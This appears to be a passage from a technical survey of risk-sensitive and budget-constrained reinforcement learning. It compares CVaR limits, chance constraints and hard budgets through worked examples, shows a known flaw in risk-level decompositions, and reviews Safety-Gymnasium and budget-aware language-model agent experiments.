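Caution raises profit in the worst 5% of runs by only about 3.5%, but it makes a disastrous run nearly nine times less likely. The reduction is larger for worse outcomes, since caution cuts the chance of earning less than half the best average profit by a factor of less than two, and the chance of earning less than a third of it by a factor of five. How much risk-sensitivity matters in this shop therefore depends on which bad outcomes one wants to avoid. These figures understate what caution can achieve, because policies that remember their past profit can cut the smallest of these probabilities by a further factor of about twenty.

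In the last column, applying the risk measure at every step, though convenient to compute, gave worse tail outcomes than ignoring risk altogether. When the measure was the chance of earning less than half the best average profit, the resulting policy was certain to earn less than that. A policy can therefore be optimal for an objective that sounds cautious and still do worse in the bad runs the designer cares about.

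### Small effects and large ones

In some problems the agent has little control over risk. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, study an assignment problem in which eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time and the agent assigns each to a different one of eight workers, who vary in skill. The reward for each job is its value times the worker's skill. At each step, the cautious agent considers two random outcomes and gives half the weight to the worse one and half to their average.

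Risk aversion lowered the average reward by 0.7%, from 2.449 to 2.432, and the standard deviation by about 4%, from 0.608 to 0.585. The policies were learned, but the risk-neutral one came within 0.0004 of the exact optimum, so training error can hardly explain the gap. Ruszczyński and Zhang say the effect is small because risk is hard to control in this problem. The agent has to process every job and can't influence what the jobs are worth.

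Their exact cautious policy differs little from the risk-neutral one. Under their formula, the cautious agent behaves like a risk-neutral agent that expects future jobs to be less valuable. Suppose two jobs and two workers are left, and job values are uniform between 0 and 1. A risk-neutral agent gives the current job to the better worker if the job is worth more than 0.5, the average value of the last job. The cautious agent's threshold is about 0.417. The two agents differ at this step only when the job's value falls between those thresholds, about one time in twelve.

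A cautious policy can also raise the average cost a great deal for a small improvement in the tail. Wang and colleagues consider a machine that wears out through six stages. Keeping it costs 0 per period at the first stage and 3 more at each stage after that, reaching 12 at the fifth. Replacing it costs 15 and is compulsory at the sixth. Every cost includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They calculated the results of all 32 deterministic policies.

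| Policy | Average cost per period | Average of the worst tenth of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Replace from the fourth stage: lowest average | 6.01 | 15.47 |
| Replace only at the sixth: lowest CVaR | 8.13 | 15.22 |

The second policy's average cost is 35% higher and its CVaR is 1.6% lower. It replaces the machine in about 14% of periods, compared with 24% for the first. Both figures exceed a tenth, so the worst tenth of periods under each policy consists almost entirely of replacements. The first policy makes more replacements, so its worst tenth includes only those with the most unlucky noise, while the second policy's includes most of its replacements, some of which had good luck. The CVaR gain of 0.25 comes almost entirely from this difference in luck, and few factory managers would run worn-out machines to get it. A CVaR limit of 15.5 would have permitted the cheaper policy, which is a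 practical argument for constraining tail risk rather than minimising it.

Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, found much larger effects in four test problems. They compared the policy with the best average result to one chosen first for the best results in the worst 2% of runs and then, among policies tied on that measure, for the best average. They tested each policy in 20,000 runs.

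| Problem | Average: risk-neutral | Average: cautious | Worst 2%: risk-neutral | Worst 2%: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking a shop (profit) | 164 | 150 | −16 | 13 |
| Betting with a stake of 5 (final money) | 42 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Searching for sunken treasure (cost) | 315 | 352 | 575 | 503 |
| Driving across Los Angeles (minutes) | 120 | 164 | 316 | 211 |

In the shop, the owner gives up 9% of average profit to make a profit instead of a loss in the worst runs, a trade that many small businesses would accept. The treasure hunt involves a similar trade-off. A submarine has 15 steps to reach one of several treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. The risk-neutral policy sometimes runs out of time before reaching any treasure and receives a penalty of 575.

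In the betting game, an agent this cautious never bets. The rules allow a bet of up to 5 in each of ten rounds. The agent wins with probability 0.7, hits a jackpot worth ten times its bet with probability 0.05, and otherwise loses what it bet. The risk-neutral agent ends with 42 on average but loses everything in the worst 2% of games. By not betting, the cautious agent protects its stake of 5 but gives up an average gain of 37.

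The Los Angeles drivers choose between freeways, which are usually fast but can jam, and slower connecting roads. Optimising for the worst fiftieth of journeys adds 44 minutes to the average journey and takes 105 minutes off the worst ones. That might be worthwhile for an ambulance, but it probably isn't for a commuter. Part of this effect reflects a choice by Rigter and colleagues, who took travel times from real traffic sensors but raised the probability of the slowest freeway times to simulate rare jams. When the agent is less cautious and optimises for the worst fifth of journeys, the average rises by only 13 minutes, from 120 to 133, while the worst fifth shorten from 218 minutes to 172.

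### Equal tails, different averages

The cautious policies in that table needed a second criterion because CVaR alone often doesn't determine which action the agent should take. Rigter and colleagues give a small example at α = 0.1. With probability 0.1, the agent lands in a bad state and incurs a cost of 10. Otherwise it reaches a good state and chooses between three actions. The first has the lowest worst-case cost. The second has a lower average cost than the first, and its total cost never exceeds 10. The third sometimes leads to a total cost of 20.

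The worst tenth of episodes already cost 10 each. The first two actions can't lead to a higher cost, so both give a CVaR of 10, although their averages differ. Only the last action raises CVaR. More generally, Rigter and colleagues prove that an agent following a CVaR-optimal policy can switch to any other behaviour partway through an episode without affecting CVaR, as long as the total cost is then certain not to exceed VaR. Costs below VaR are outside the tail, so they can affect only the average.

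The adversary method of Chow, Tamar and colleagues keeps minimising the worst case even after an episode can no longer end up in the tail, so it stays cautious when it no longer needs to. In the shop, it made an average profit of 114, compared with 150 for the policy that switches to seeking profit at that point, and the two had practically the same results in the worst 2% of runs. In the betting game at α = 0.2, the older method stops after a jackpot, while the newer one keeps betting with money it can afford to lose and ends with 24 on average instead of 17.

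Comparisons that use an agent maximising CVaR alone can therefore exaggerate how much average return must be given up for caution, because part of the loss may not improve safety at all. This problem mostly disappears when CVaR is a constraint and average return is the objective, because the agent then looks for the highest average return among the policies that meet the constraint. Rigter and colleagues object that it can be hard to choose a CVaR limit that is achievable and produces the intended degree of caution.

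### The decision that has to exist

In all these cases, the agent must be able to reach a decision where reducing tail harm also lowers average return. To see why, suppose policy N is best under the average limit, policy S is best under a stricter limit, and no other policy ties with either. N must break the stricter limit, or it would still be the best choice. S meets that limit, so it does less harm in the tail. S also meets the average limit, but N is the best policy under that limit, so S must have a lower average return. N and S must act differently in some situation the agent can reach, because otherwise their results would be identical.

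A cautious choice in a given state matters only if the agent can reach that state. In the battery problem, policies that differ only at storage levels outside their common cycle have the same long-run costs, so caution at those levels makes no difference. The amount of average return at stake also matters. With a job worth 0.45, the assignment agent can do little more than choose between two workers, whereas a Los Angeles driver can avoid a jam that would add hours.

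Before building anything risk-sensitive, an engineer can test whether the stricter limits would change the best policy. The test is to find the best policy under the average limit and calculate its CVaR and worst case. If both are within the budget, the stricter limits would select the same policy. If not, the engineer should check for ties, because another policy with the same average return may pass, as in the corridor-crossing example.

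## How the remaining budget changes decisions during an episode

The hospital robot commits to one of its three behaviours before it leaves the charging dock. In many tasks, though, an agent can change course partway through an episode based on how much harm it has already done. Doing so can account for a large part of the return under a CVaR limit, a chance constraint or a hard budget, but it adds nothing under an average limit.

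### A trip with two legs

Suppose a trip has two legs and a safety budget of 10. The first leg uses either 0 or 8 of the budget with equal chance, whatever the agent does. On the second leg, the agent can go fast, which uses 4 and earns a reward of 5, or slowly, which uses none and earns a reward of 2. The second leg always starts from the same place, so the agent can't tell from its position how much the first leg used.

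If the budget limits only the average cost, the agent should always go fast, for a return of 5. Its average cost is 8, which is within the budget, although half the trips cost 12. If the budget is a hard limit on every trip, an agent that can't see what it has spent must always go slowly, because the first leg might already have cost 8. Its return is then 2. An agent that can see its remaining budget goes fast after a free first leg and slowly after a costly one. Its average return is 3.5, and it never spends more than 8.

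| Limit of 10 on | Return without seeing the remaining budget | Return when seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| the average | 5 | 5 |
| 90% of trips (chance constraint) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.65 |
| every trip | 2 | 3.5 |

The chance constraint lets the agent finish over budget on a tenth of trips, so it can go fast after a fifth of the costly first legs. Under the CVaR limit, it can go fast after only a tenth of them. At that rate, 5% of trips cost 12 and the rest of the worst tenth cost 8, for an average of 10 across the worst tenth. An agent that can't see its spending can't go fast any more often than this on trips that began with a free leg, because it has to use the same share for all its trips.

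The average limit doesn't bind here, but even if it did, remembering the first leg's cost wouldn't raise the return. If the average limit were 6, the first leg would use 4 on average, leaving enough to go fast on half the trips. The return would be 3.5 whichever half the agent picked, and only the spread of total costs would change. Going fast after free first legs gives total costs of 4 and 8, while going fast after costly ones gives 0 and 12.

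*Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an agent gains from remembering its cost so far, using an invented task where it repeatedly decides how often to take a high-reward, high-cost option. With a limit of 15 on average cost, the best return was 15.00 with or without this memory. When the limit applied to the worst half of episodes, the best return was 12.07 without memory and 14.40 with it. When it applied to the worst tenth, the returns were 9.40 and 13.93. Protecting the worst tenth therefore reduces the return by about 7%, but an engineer who tried only policies without memory would conclude that it reduces the return by 37%.

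### A threshold that moves

For a hard budget, the agent needs to track the budget minus the cost so far, as in Sauté RL. For CVaR, it needs to track a slightly different quantity, which Bäuerle and Ott (2011) identified in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR in terms of the average excess over a threshold $z$. To minimise CVaR, an agent can therefore choose a threshold first and then look for the policy with the smallest average excess over it.

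To make this second problem an ordinary Markov decision process, they add the remaining threshold to the state. The pair $(s,z)$ becomes $(s',z-c)$ after a step that costs $c$. Nothing counts until the end of the episode, when the agent pays for whatever excess there is. Without discounting, the Bellman equation, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state, is

$$V_T(s,z)=(-z)^+,\qquad V_t(s,z)=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\,z-c)\big].$$

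Bäuerle and Ott's version discounts future costs by a factor γ, so the update becomes $z'=(z-c)/\gamma$. Dividing by γ accounts for the fact that a cost at the next step counts for less than the same cost now. With γ = 0.9, an agent with a threshold of 10 that incurs a cost of 1 has 9 left, which covers 10 units of cost at the next step.

Once the agent has found the best policy for every starting threshold, it picks the threshold that gives the lowest CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the current state and the remaining threshold contain everything useful in the history. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves the same for tasks of fixed length without discounting. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, traces the general technique back at least to a 1977 paper that proposed a "summary space" for expected-utility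 problems.

Under a CVaR limit, the agent also collects reward, and it receives a penalty of κ for each unit over the threshold at the end of the episode. In the two-leg trip, the best threshold is 8, below the budget of 10. If the first leg uses none of that 8, the agent should go fast on the second leg because doing so brings no penalty. If the first leg leaves nothing, going fast is worth 5 − 4κ and going slowly is worth 2, so the agent should go slowly when κ is above 0.75. When κ is exactly 0.75, both choices have the same value, and the agent can randomise between them in the proportions that bring its CVaR up to the limit.

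*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses the same kind of augmented state, but the final value is 1 if the remaining amount is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When the budget is for harm, the average of this value is the probability of finishing within the budget, which a chance constraint limits.

### Behaviour near the limit and beyond it

These final values lead to different behaviour as an episode goes on. Suppose an agent has one decision left and must choose between a certain harm of 5 and a 10% chance of a harm of 40. Both options earn the same reward, but the gamble has the lower average harm, 4.

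| Amount left | Smaller average excess (CVaR) | Higher chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | equal | equal |
| 5 | certain 5 | certain 5 |
| 4 | certain 5 | gamble |
| 0 | gamble | gamble |
| −10 | gamble | equal |

With 40 left in the budget, neither option can take the agent past the limit, so it can pursue reward. Good luck can give an agent this freedom, which is why Rigter and colleagues' gambler could bet again after a jackpot. With 5 left, both rules favour the certain harm, which just fits within the budget.

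When the remaining budget is 4, the two agents choose differently. The certain harm would exceed the limit by 1 and the gamble by 3.6 on average, so the CVaR agent chooses the certain harm. An agent that minimises only the probability of exceeding the limit chooses the gamble, even though it could cause a harm of 40, because the certain harm would definitely exceed the limit.

Once the limit is broken, the chance constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid further harm, since the episode already counts as a violation. A robot that has exceeded its crowding allowance could spend another hundred seconds among visitors to make one more delivery. The CVaR agent is still penalised for every further unit of harm. Bäuerle and Ott show that when the remaining budget is below zero, its score is the average further harm plus the excess so far. It therefore acts like a risk-neutral agent that puts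 a large weight on harm, and it takes the gamble in the last row because the gamble's average further harm is 4, compared with 5 for the alternative.

A designer who uses a chance constraint because regulators state the rule that way should therefore also limit or penalise the size of any excess. A hard budget needs a fallback rule too, to limit the damage if something the model left out pushes the robot over budget. Solving the hard-budget problem doesn't determine what the robot should do then, because a policy that always keeps the budget never reaches a state in which it has exceeded it.

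### Budgets for the cost still to come

In some research, the agent's "budget" limits the average cost from now on, regardless of the cost already incurred. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) introduced *budgeted Markov decision processes*, whose solution gives the best policy and its value for every available budget, whereas an ordinary CMDP is solved for a budget fixed in advance. The main example in the paper's extended version is an advertiser with a large population of customers. Boutilier and Lu prove that the best value rises with the budget at a diminishing rate, so the advertiser can compare customers by how much value a little more spending on each would add.

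*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended this to tasks where the agent has to learn how the world behaves. The policy takes a state and a budget as input, and outputs an action and the budget for the next step. The agent only has to allot budgets so that the average future cost stays within the current budget, and it doesn't have to subtract the cost it has just incurred.

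In the two-leg trip with an average limit of 6, the first leg uses 4 on average, so the policy allots 2 to the second, whether the first leg cost 0 or 8. With an allowance of 2, the agent chooses the slow leg, which costs 0, and the fast leg, which costs 4, equally often. A quarter of all trips therefore cost 12. Brahmanage and Kumar's update for random environments keeps only an average within the budget for the same reason.

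This makes budgeted processes a flexible way to handle average limits, because an operator can make a driving policy more or less cautious without retraining it. However, individual episodes can still exceed the limit, and budgeted processes are harder to solve than ordinary problems. Carrara and colleagues prove that their Bellman update isn't a contraction (a rule that brings any two estimates closer together each time it is applied), so repeating it isn't guaranteed to converge, although it did in their simulated dialogue and driving tasks.

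### Plans that stop being best partway through

Under the CVaR limit, the two-leg agent plans to go fast after a tenth of its costly first legs. Suppose an engineer asks it to plan again after a costly first leg, with the same limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes. It has already spent 8. If it now goes fast with probability $q \le 0.1$, the worst tenth of outcomes averages $8+40q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.05. The new plan allows half as many fast legs as the old one, though nothing unexpected has happened.

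This is *time inconsistency*, which arises because the worst tenth covers different outcomes at each point. Half of all trips begin with a costly first leg, so the worst tenth of all trips is the worst fifth of that half. The original plan used α = 0.2 for these trips, and the engineer's request tightened this to 0.1. If the agent replans after every first leg, its return falls from 3.65 to 3.575.

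Bäuerle and Ott point out that the inconsistency disappears if the decision maker keeps the original threshold instead of α. The agent continues to minimise the average excess over what remains of that threshold, so a plan that was best at the start stays best. A controller that replans at every step, as many robots do, should therefore carry its remaining threshold forward instead of recalculating CVaR from scratch.

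Another response is to build the recalculation into the objective. *Nested* or *iterated* risk measures apply CVaR at the last step, then apply it to that result at the step before, and so on back to the start. Plans made this way are consistent, and the agent needs no record of past costs. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues note in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) that this lets an agent control risk tightly throughout. That might suit a task where a new operator takes over at each step and cares only about what comes next.

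However, the nested score isn't the CVaR of total harm, and the two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose that on one route a tray comes loose on 10% of shifts, and a loose tray has a 10% chance of falling on someone, which counts as 100 units of harm. A tray then falls on someone on 1% of shifts, so this route has an average harm of 1 and a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1. On another route the robot crowds people for 20 seconds on every shift, so the average harm and the CVaR are both 20.

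The nested calculation starts with the tray already loose. The worst tenth of outcomes from there all have a harm of 100, so the loose tray scores 100. One step earlier, the worst tenth of shifts are those where the tray comes loose, so the whole route also scores 100. In effect, the calculation scores the route by the worst tenth of the worst tenth of outcomes. A nested agent therefore takes the second route, even though it has twice the tail harm and twenty times the average harm of the first. Chow, Tamar and colleagues criticised the same excess of caution in planners whose adversary gets its full power at every step. Nested measures also did badly in the inventory test.

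Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) make similar criticisms in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, and add that nested policies tend to be harder to interpret. A safety regulator can check a claim about the worst tenth of shifts by counting shifts, but has no comparable count for the nested score.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

The remaining threshold can take any value in a wide range, which makes the augmented problem large. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed an alternative that many later papers adopted. The agent tracks its current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, and plans for every level at once. In the two-leg trip, this level would start at 0.1 and rise to 0.2 after a costly first leg.

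The idea rests on a correct formula. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the next state is $s$, and let $\zeta_s$ be the share of the tail that passes through $s$. For returns, where the tail contains the lowest outcomes,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s).$$

The minimum is over all ways of dividing the tail among the next states, provided that no state supplies more than its own probability. The formula is correct for a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. To find the best policy, Chow, Tamar and colleagues let the agent choose its best action inside the sum, separately for each state and risk level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this step is wrong.

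In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal chance. In the first, it chooses between a sure return of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it receives 10. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the losses, which make up 20% of all episodes, and returns of 10, which make up the other 30%, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the method gives 4.

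To see where the 4 comes from, let ζ be the share of the tail that passes through the first state. The sum in the formula is 10 − 10ζ with the sure 0, and the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50 with the gamble. The method takes the better action at each ζ, then finds the ζ that gives the lowest result. This is ζ = 0.6, where both actions give 4. But for an agent that has settled on the sure 0, the worst division is ζ = 1, which gives 0. The method doesn't select ζ = 1 because it assumes the agent would switch to the gamble there, which averages 40. In effect, it lets the agent see how the adversary has divided the tail before the agent acts.

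The error can also affect which action the agent chooses. The two actions tie at 0.6, so an agent that follows the method may choose the gamble and end up with −14 after a forecast of 4. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues note that engineers had already applied the approach to motion planning for automated vehicles.

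Godbout and Durand trace the gap to two conflicting requirements on the risk level. The level in each state must be the one implied by the true worst case, and at that level the policy must choose the action it actually took. In the counterexample, the worst case for the sure 0 implies level 1 in the first state, but at level 1 the policy would have gambled, so no assignment of levels satisfies both requirements.

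They also show that a better algorithm would not make one policy optimal for every degree of caution. In a related problem with three actions, the second action is best when α is below 0.375, the third between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the first above 0.6875. But an agent that starts at α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and follows the right policy for that α reaches the same state at the same risk level, 0.5. A policy based only on the state and risk level therefore can't choose the best action in all three cases.

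VaR doesn't have this problem because, as Hau and colleagues show, it equals a maximum over ways of dividing the risk level, and two maximisations can be done in either order. The problem is worse for entropic value at risk than for CVaR, because an earlier decomposition by Ni and Lai gives wrong answers even for a fixed policy. Methods that track the accumulated cost or reward are unaffected.

### Charging for harm as it happens

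Given that result, designers are back to using Bäuerle and Ott's threshold, which has practical problems. The agent learns its result only at the end of the episode, so it is hard to tell which of a thousand steps caused the excess. The infinite-horizon version can also mislead a learning algorithm. Its Bellman equation has no cost at individual steps, and each update multiplies the previous estimate by γ. Muni and colleagues prove that the equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, and such algorithms usually work with bounded functions. With γ = 0.95, a hundred updates shrink a bounded starting estimate to at most 0.6% of its original size, whatever the true risk. The correct solution grows without limit as the threshold falls further below zero, so an algorithm has to start from a special class of unbounded functions to find it.

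Their remedy is to charge for the excess when it occurs. In terms of harm, a step that costs $c$ when the remaining threshold is $z$ incurs a charge of

$$(c-z)^+-(-z)^+ .$$

Suppose the threshold is 8 and each of three steps has a safety cost of 5. The old method applies a penalty of 7 at the end. The new one applies no penalty for the first step, 2 for the second, which crosses the threshold, and 5 for the third. The total is still 7, so the best policy doesn't change, but the agent learns immediately which steps added to the excess. With these penalties, repeated updates converge to the correct value from any bounded starting estimate.

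The threshold also needs to cover only a limited range, because no possible future cost could reach a threshold beyond a certain size. Muni and colleagues divide this range into a grid and bound the resulting error, which shrinks as the grid becomes finer. A single run gives the best policy for every starting threshold, and α is needed only to choose which threshold to start from. Tracking the threshold therefore solves the problem for all degrees of caution at once, which tracking the risk level was meant to do. Muni and colleagues developed the method for maximising CVaR, but a designer with a CVaR limit could subtract the same charges from the reward, multiplied by a suitable weight.

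### Language models that can see what they have left

Agents built on language models also have budgets, but these usually limit computing effort rather than harm. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told such agents their total and remaining budget in words at every turn. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. The budget limited the number of turns, the number of app calls or the amount of text generated.

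Even when told their budget, the untrained models failed to complete most tasks within it. With 36 turns allowed, the larger model completed 37% and the smaller one 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but these agents still often exceeded the budget, and the amount they used hardly changed with the stated budget. Agents whose training reward depended on the budget did adjust, making about 1.9 app calls per turn when they had 10 turns and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn regardless of budget.

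Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of making the reward depend on the budget. The table shows four of them. For each method, it gives the average gap between its rate of success within budget and the best rate any method achieved at the same budget.

| Treatment of overspending in training | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Penalty for how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.92 |
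| No reward for the episode | 3.33 |
| Reward of −1 for the episode | 6.00 |
| Episode stops at the budget | 7.56 |

The harsh penalty of −1 generally produced the best compliance but fewer successes, perhaps because agents became hesitant near the limit. Stopping training episodes at the budget did worst of these four. An agent that is allowed to exceed the budget in training, but loses its reward when it does, can learn from the actions that put it over the limit. All methods used the same single random seed in each setting, so the difference between the top two rows may be chance.

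The first method sets a separate penalty for exceeding each budget. If a single limit covered all the budgets together, an agent could exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying under the generous ones.

Withholding the reward works like a chance constraint, in that an agent already over budget gains nothing by limiting the overrun. In theory the overrun could then grow without limit, but in these experiments it was comparatively small, probably because it stops growing when the agent finishes the task. A delivery robot that earns more reward the longer it stays out would not have this stopping point.

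The trained agents also handled budgets they had not seen in training and, without retraining, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. None stayed within budget every time. An operator can enforce a compute limit by stopping the agent when it reaches the budget, but switching off a robot doesn't undo a collision that has already put it over budget.

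## Whether trained agents behave differently

When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, researchers can check whether a stricter constraint changes the best policy. Neural-network agents seldom reach the best policy, so when two of them behave differently, the cause may be the constraint or the training. Two studies from 2026 used the same simulated robots and the same budget. In one, a stricter constraint nearly eliminated over-budget episodes on some crowded navigation tasks, but in the other, none of the constraints kept the worst navigation episodes within budget.

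### The Safety Gymnasium benchmark

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym, an older set of tasks from OpenAI. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot such as Point or Car crosses a flat area with obstacles. In Goal tasks it drives to a target, and a new target appears each time it arrives. In Button tasks it has to touch the highlighted button, in Push tasks it moves a box to a target, and in Circle tasks it earns reward by circling without crossing a boundary. A name such as CarGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level. Depending on the task, the robot incurs cost when it enters hazard areas, touches vases or pillars, or bumps into moving objects called gremlins. In the locomotion tasks, a robot such as the two-legged HalfCheetah earns reward for moving forwards and incurs cost when it breaks a speed limit.

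An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each kind of violation adds one unit of cost per step. A budget of 25 allows about 25 steps in a hazard. The layout of a navigation task changes from episode to episode, so even a consistent policy has easy and hard episodes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that the robot in Goal tasks also gains a little reward when it moves towards its target and loses a little when it moves away, so some returns below are negative.

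The budget of 25 is a convention. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) mentions that earlier Safety Gym work used it, but sets the limit to zero. Researchers usually report only average return and average cost.

### One agent, two constraints

Moghimi and Ávila Pires call their method *utility-constrained policies*. It starts from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others, called critics, predict the reward or cost that will follow. Here the critics predict 100 quantiles of the future total instead of its average, and the agent sees its remaining budget as well as the state. Because the critics estimate a whole distribution, the researchers can swap one constraint for another and leave the rest of the agent alone. With a budget of $b$, they compare

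$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le b\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)^+\big]\le 0 .$$

The left-hand constraint is the ordinary average limit. The right-hand constraint, as written, is a hard budget that allows no excess. Training enforces it less strictly, by applying a finite penalty to each unit of excess. The total penalty therefore grows with the size of the overrun, as in the CVaR formula with its threshold fixed at the budget.

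The researchers also tolerate an average excess of one millionth over the budget. With no tolerance, the penalty could rise but never fall, so an agent whose penalty rose high early in training would stay cautious. On CarGoal1 with a budget of zero, adding the tolerance nearly doubled the return, from 13.3 to 26.2.

Each constraint comes in two versions. A *flexible* agent gets a new budget between 0 and 30 in every training episode, so that an operator can choose the budget later. The alternative is to train a separate agent for each budget. On navigation tasks, every agent trained for 3 million steps, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds (starting values for the random choices in a run). They then tested each run on 1,000 episodes. These are the results on CarGoal1 with a budget of 25:

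| Agent | Constraint on | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Flexible | excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Separate | average | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Separate | excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The constraint changed what the agents did. The flexible agent gave up 2% of its return and went over budget about a quarter as often. The separately trained agent gave up 18% and went over budget almost fifty times less often. It used only about a ninth of its budget on average, which is more cautious than a hard budget requires, so imperfect training probably explains some of the lost return.

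Caution reduces return more on harder tasks. On CarGoal2, changing the constraint from the average to the excess cut the separately trained agent's return from 22.5 to 10.4 and the flexible agent's from 14.6 to 12.5. Across the twelve Goal, Button and Push tasks, agents with a limit on the average went over budget in 28% to 52% of episodes. With a limit on the excess, the flexible agent went over in 8% to 21% of episodes and the separately trained agent in 0.7% to 9.7%, so none of these agents stayed within budget in every episode.

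The published figures don't include CVaR, but they are enough to put bounds on it. For the flexible agent with a limit on excess, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 9.4% that went over budget and another 0.6% that cost between 0 and 25. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore between

$$\frac{0.094\times 31.4}{0.1}\approx 29.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.094\times 31.4+0.006\times 25}{0.1}\approx 31.0 ,$$

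slightly too high to count as tail-safe. The same calculation gives at most 25.6 for the separately trained agent. Its CVaR would exceed 25 only if the next 9.3% of its episodes averaged more than 24.4, just below the budget, which is unlikely when the overall average is 2.9. With an average limit, well over a tenth of episodes went over budget, so the worst tenth must cost at least as much as the typical over-budget episode. That puts CVaR at 46 or more for the flexible agent and 53.6 or more for the separately trained one.

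### Four stricter constraints that failed

Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR directly and found far worse tails. They trained agents with five standard methods that limit average cost, using 1 million steps per run and mostly three seeds, and tested each run on 100 episodes. On three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

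Most of these agents had missed the average limit too. On PointGoal1, the three methods with returns of about 25 had average costs of 47 to 52. Only constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept its average cost below the limit of 25, at 19, and it had a return of just 2.9 and a CVaR of 139. These results show that standard training can leave a tail of very high costs, but they provide little evidence about the tail of a policy that gets a good return within the average limit.

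The researchers then tried four families of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, each with a single seed:

- *Feasibility gating* trains a critic to predict whether the agent can still avoid violations. In one version, the agent pursues reward where the critic predicts that it can and concentrates on safety elsewhere.
- *Budget as state* follows Sauté RL, so the agent sees its remaining budget.
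- A *tail-driven multiplier* raises the price of harm in response to the worst of the last ten training episodes, or to their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A *quantile critic* predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action and penalises the highest ones.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty for harm grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, return was near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

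A robot can achieve nothing and still do a lot of harm, probably because a cautious robot sometimes stops in a hazard, where every further step adds to the safety cost. In a separate test of another agent, the most harmful navigation episodes built up their cost over long stretches, which fits this explanation.

That agent, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration, in which the agent favours actions that might turn out well. It wasn't tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks in its main test. On PointPush1, its average cost was 20, well within the budget, but its CVaR was 204.

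### Speed limits are easier to keep

On locomotion, OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and with four of five seeds on Walker2d. The fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. OQ-SAC didn't need the tail penalty to achieve this. When Tetteh and Fleming penalised the average predicted cost instead of the highest quarter, CVaR was 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper. Removing the optimistic exploration also made little difference. All three versions penalised each unit of cost by a fixed amount, 25 units of reward on HalfCheetah and 30 on Hopper. With penalties that large, an agent has little reason to break the speed limit, whether the penalty applies to the average or the tail.

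Results from Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that the speed limit hardly restricts HalfCheetah. Their simplest agent, a risk-neutral one with a limit on average cost and no view of its remaining budget, earned 3,074 with an average cost of zero, so it was tail-safe on this task. The risk-sensitive agent, the flexible one with a limit on excess, wasn't tail-safe. It earned 3,054 and went over budget in 19.2% of episodes, though only by about 2 units each time.

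Raising the budget from 0 to 25 increased the flexible agent's return by less than 1%. The researchers saw trained agents speed early in the episode, use up the budget and then slow down. An agent that uses its whole budget this way will sometimes exceed it.

How well the agent was trained mattered more than the type of limit. On HalfCheetah, Tetteh and Fleming's version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier was also limited to an average cost of 25, but it averaged 308.

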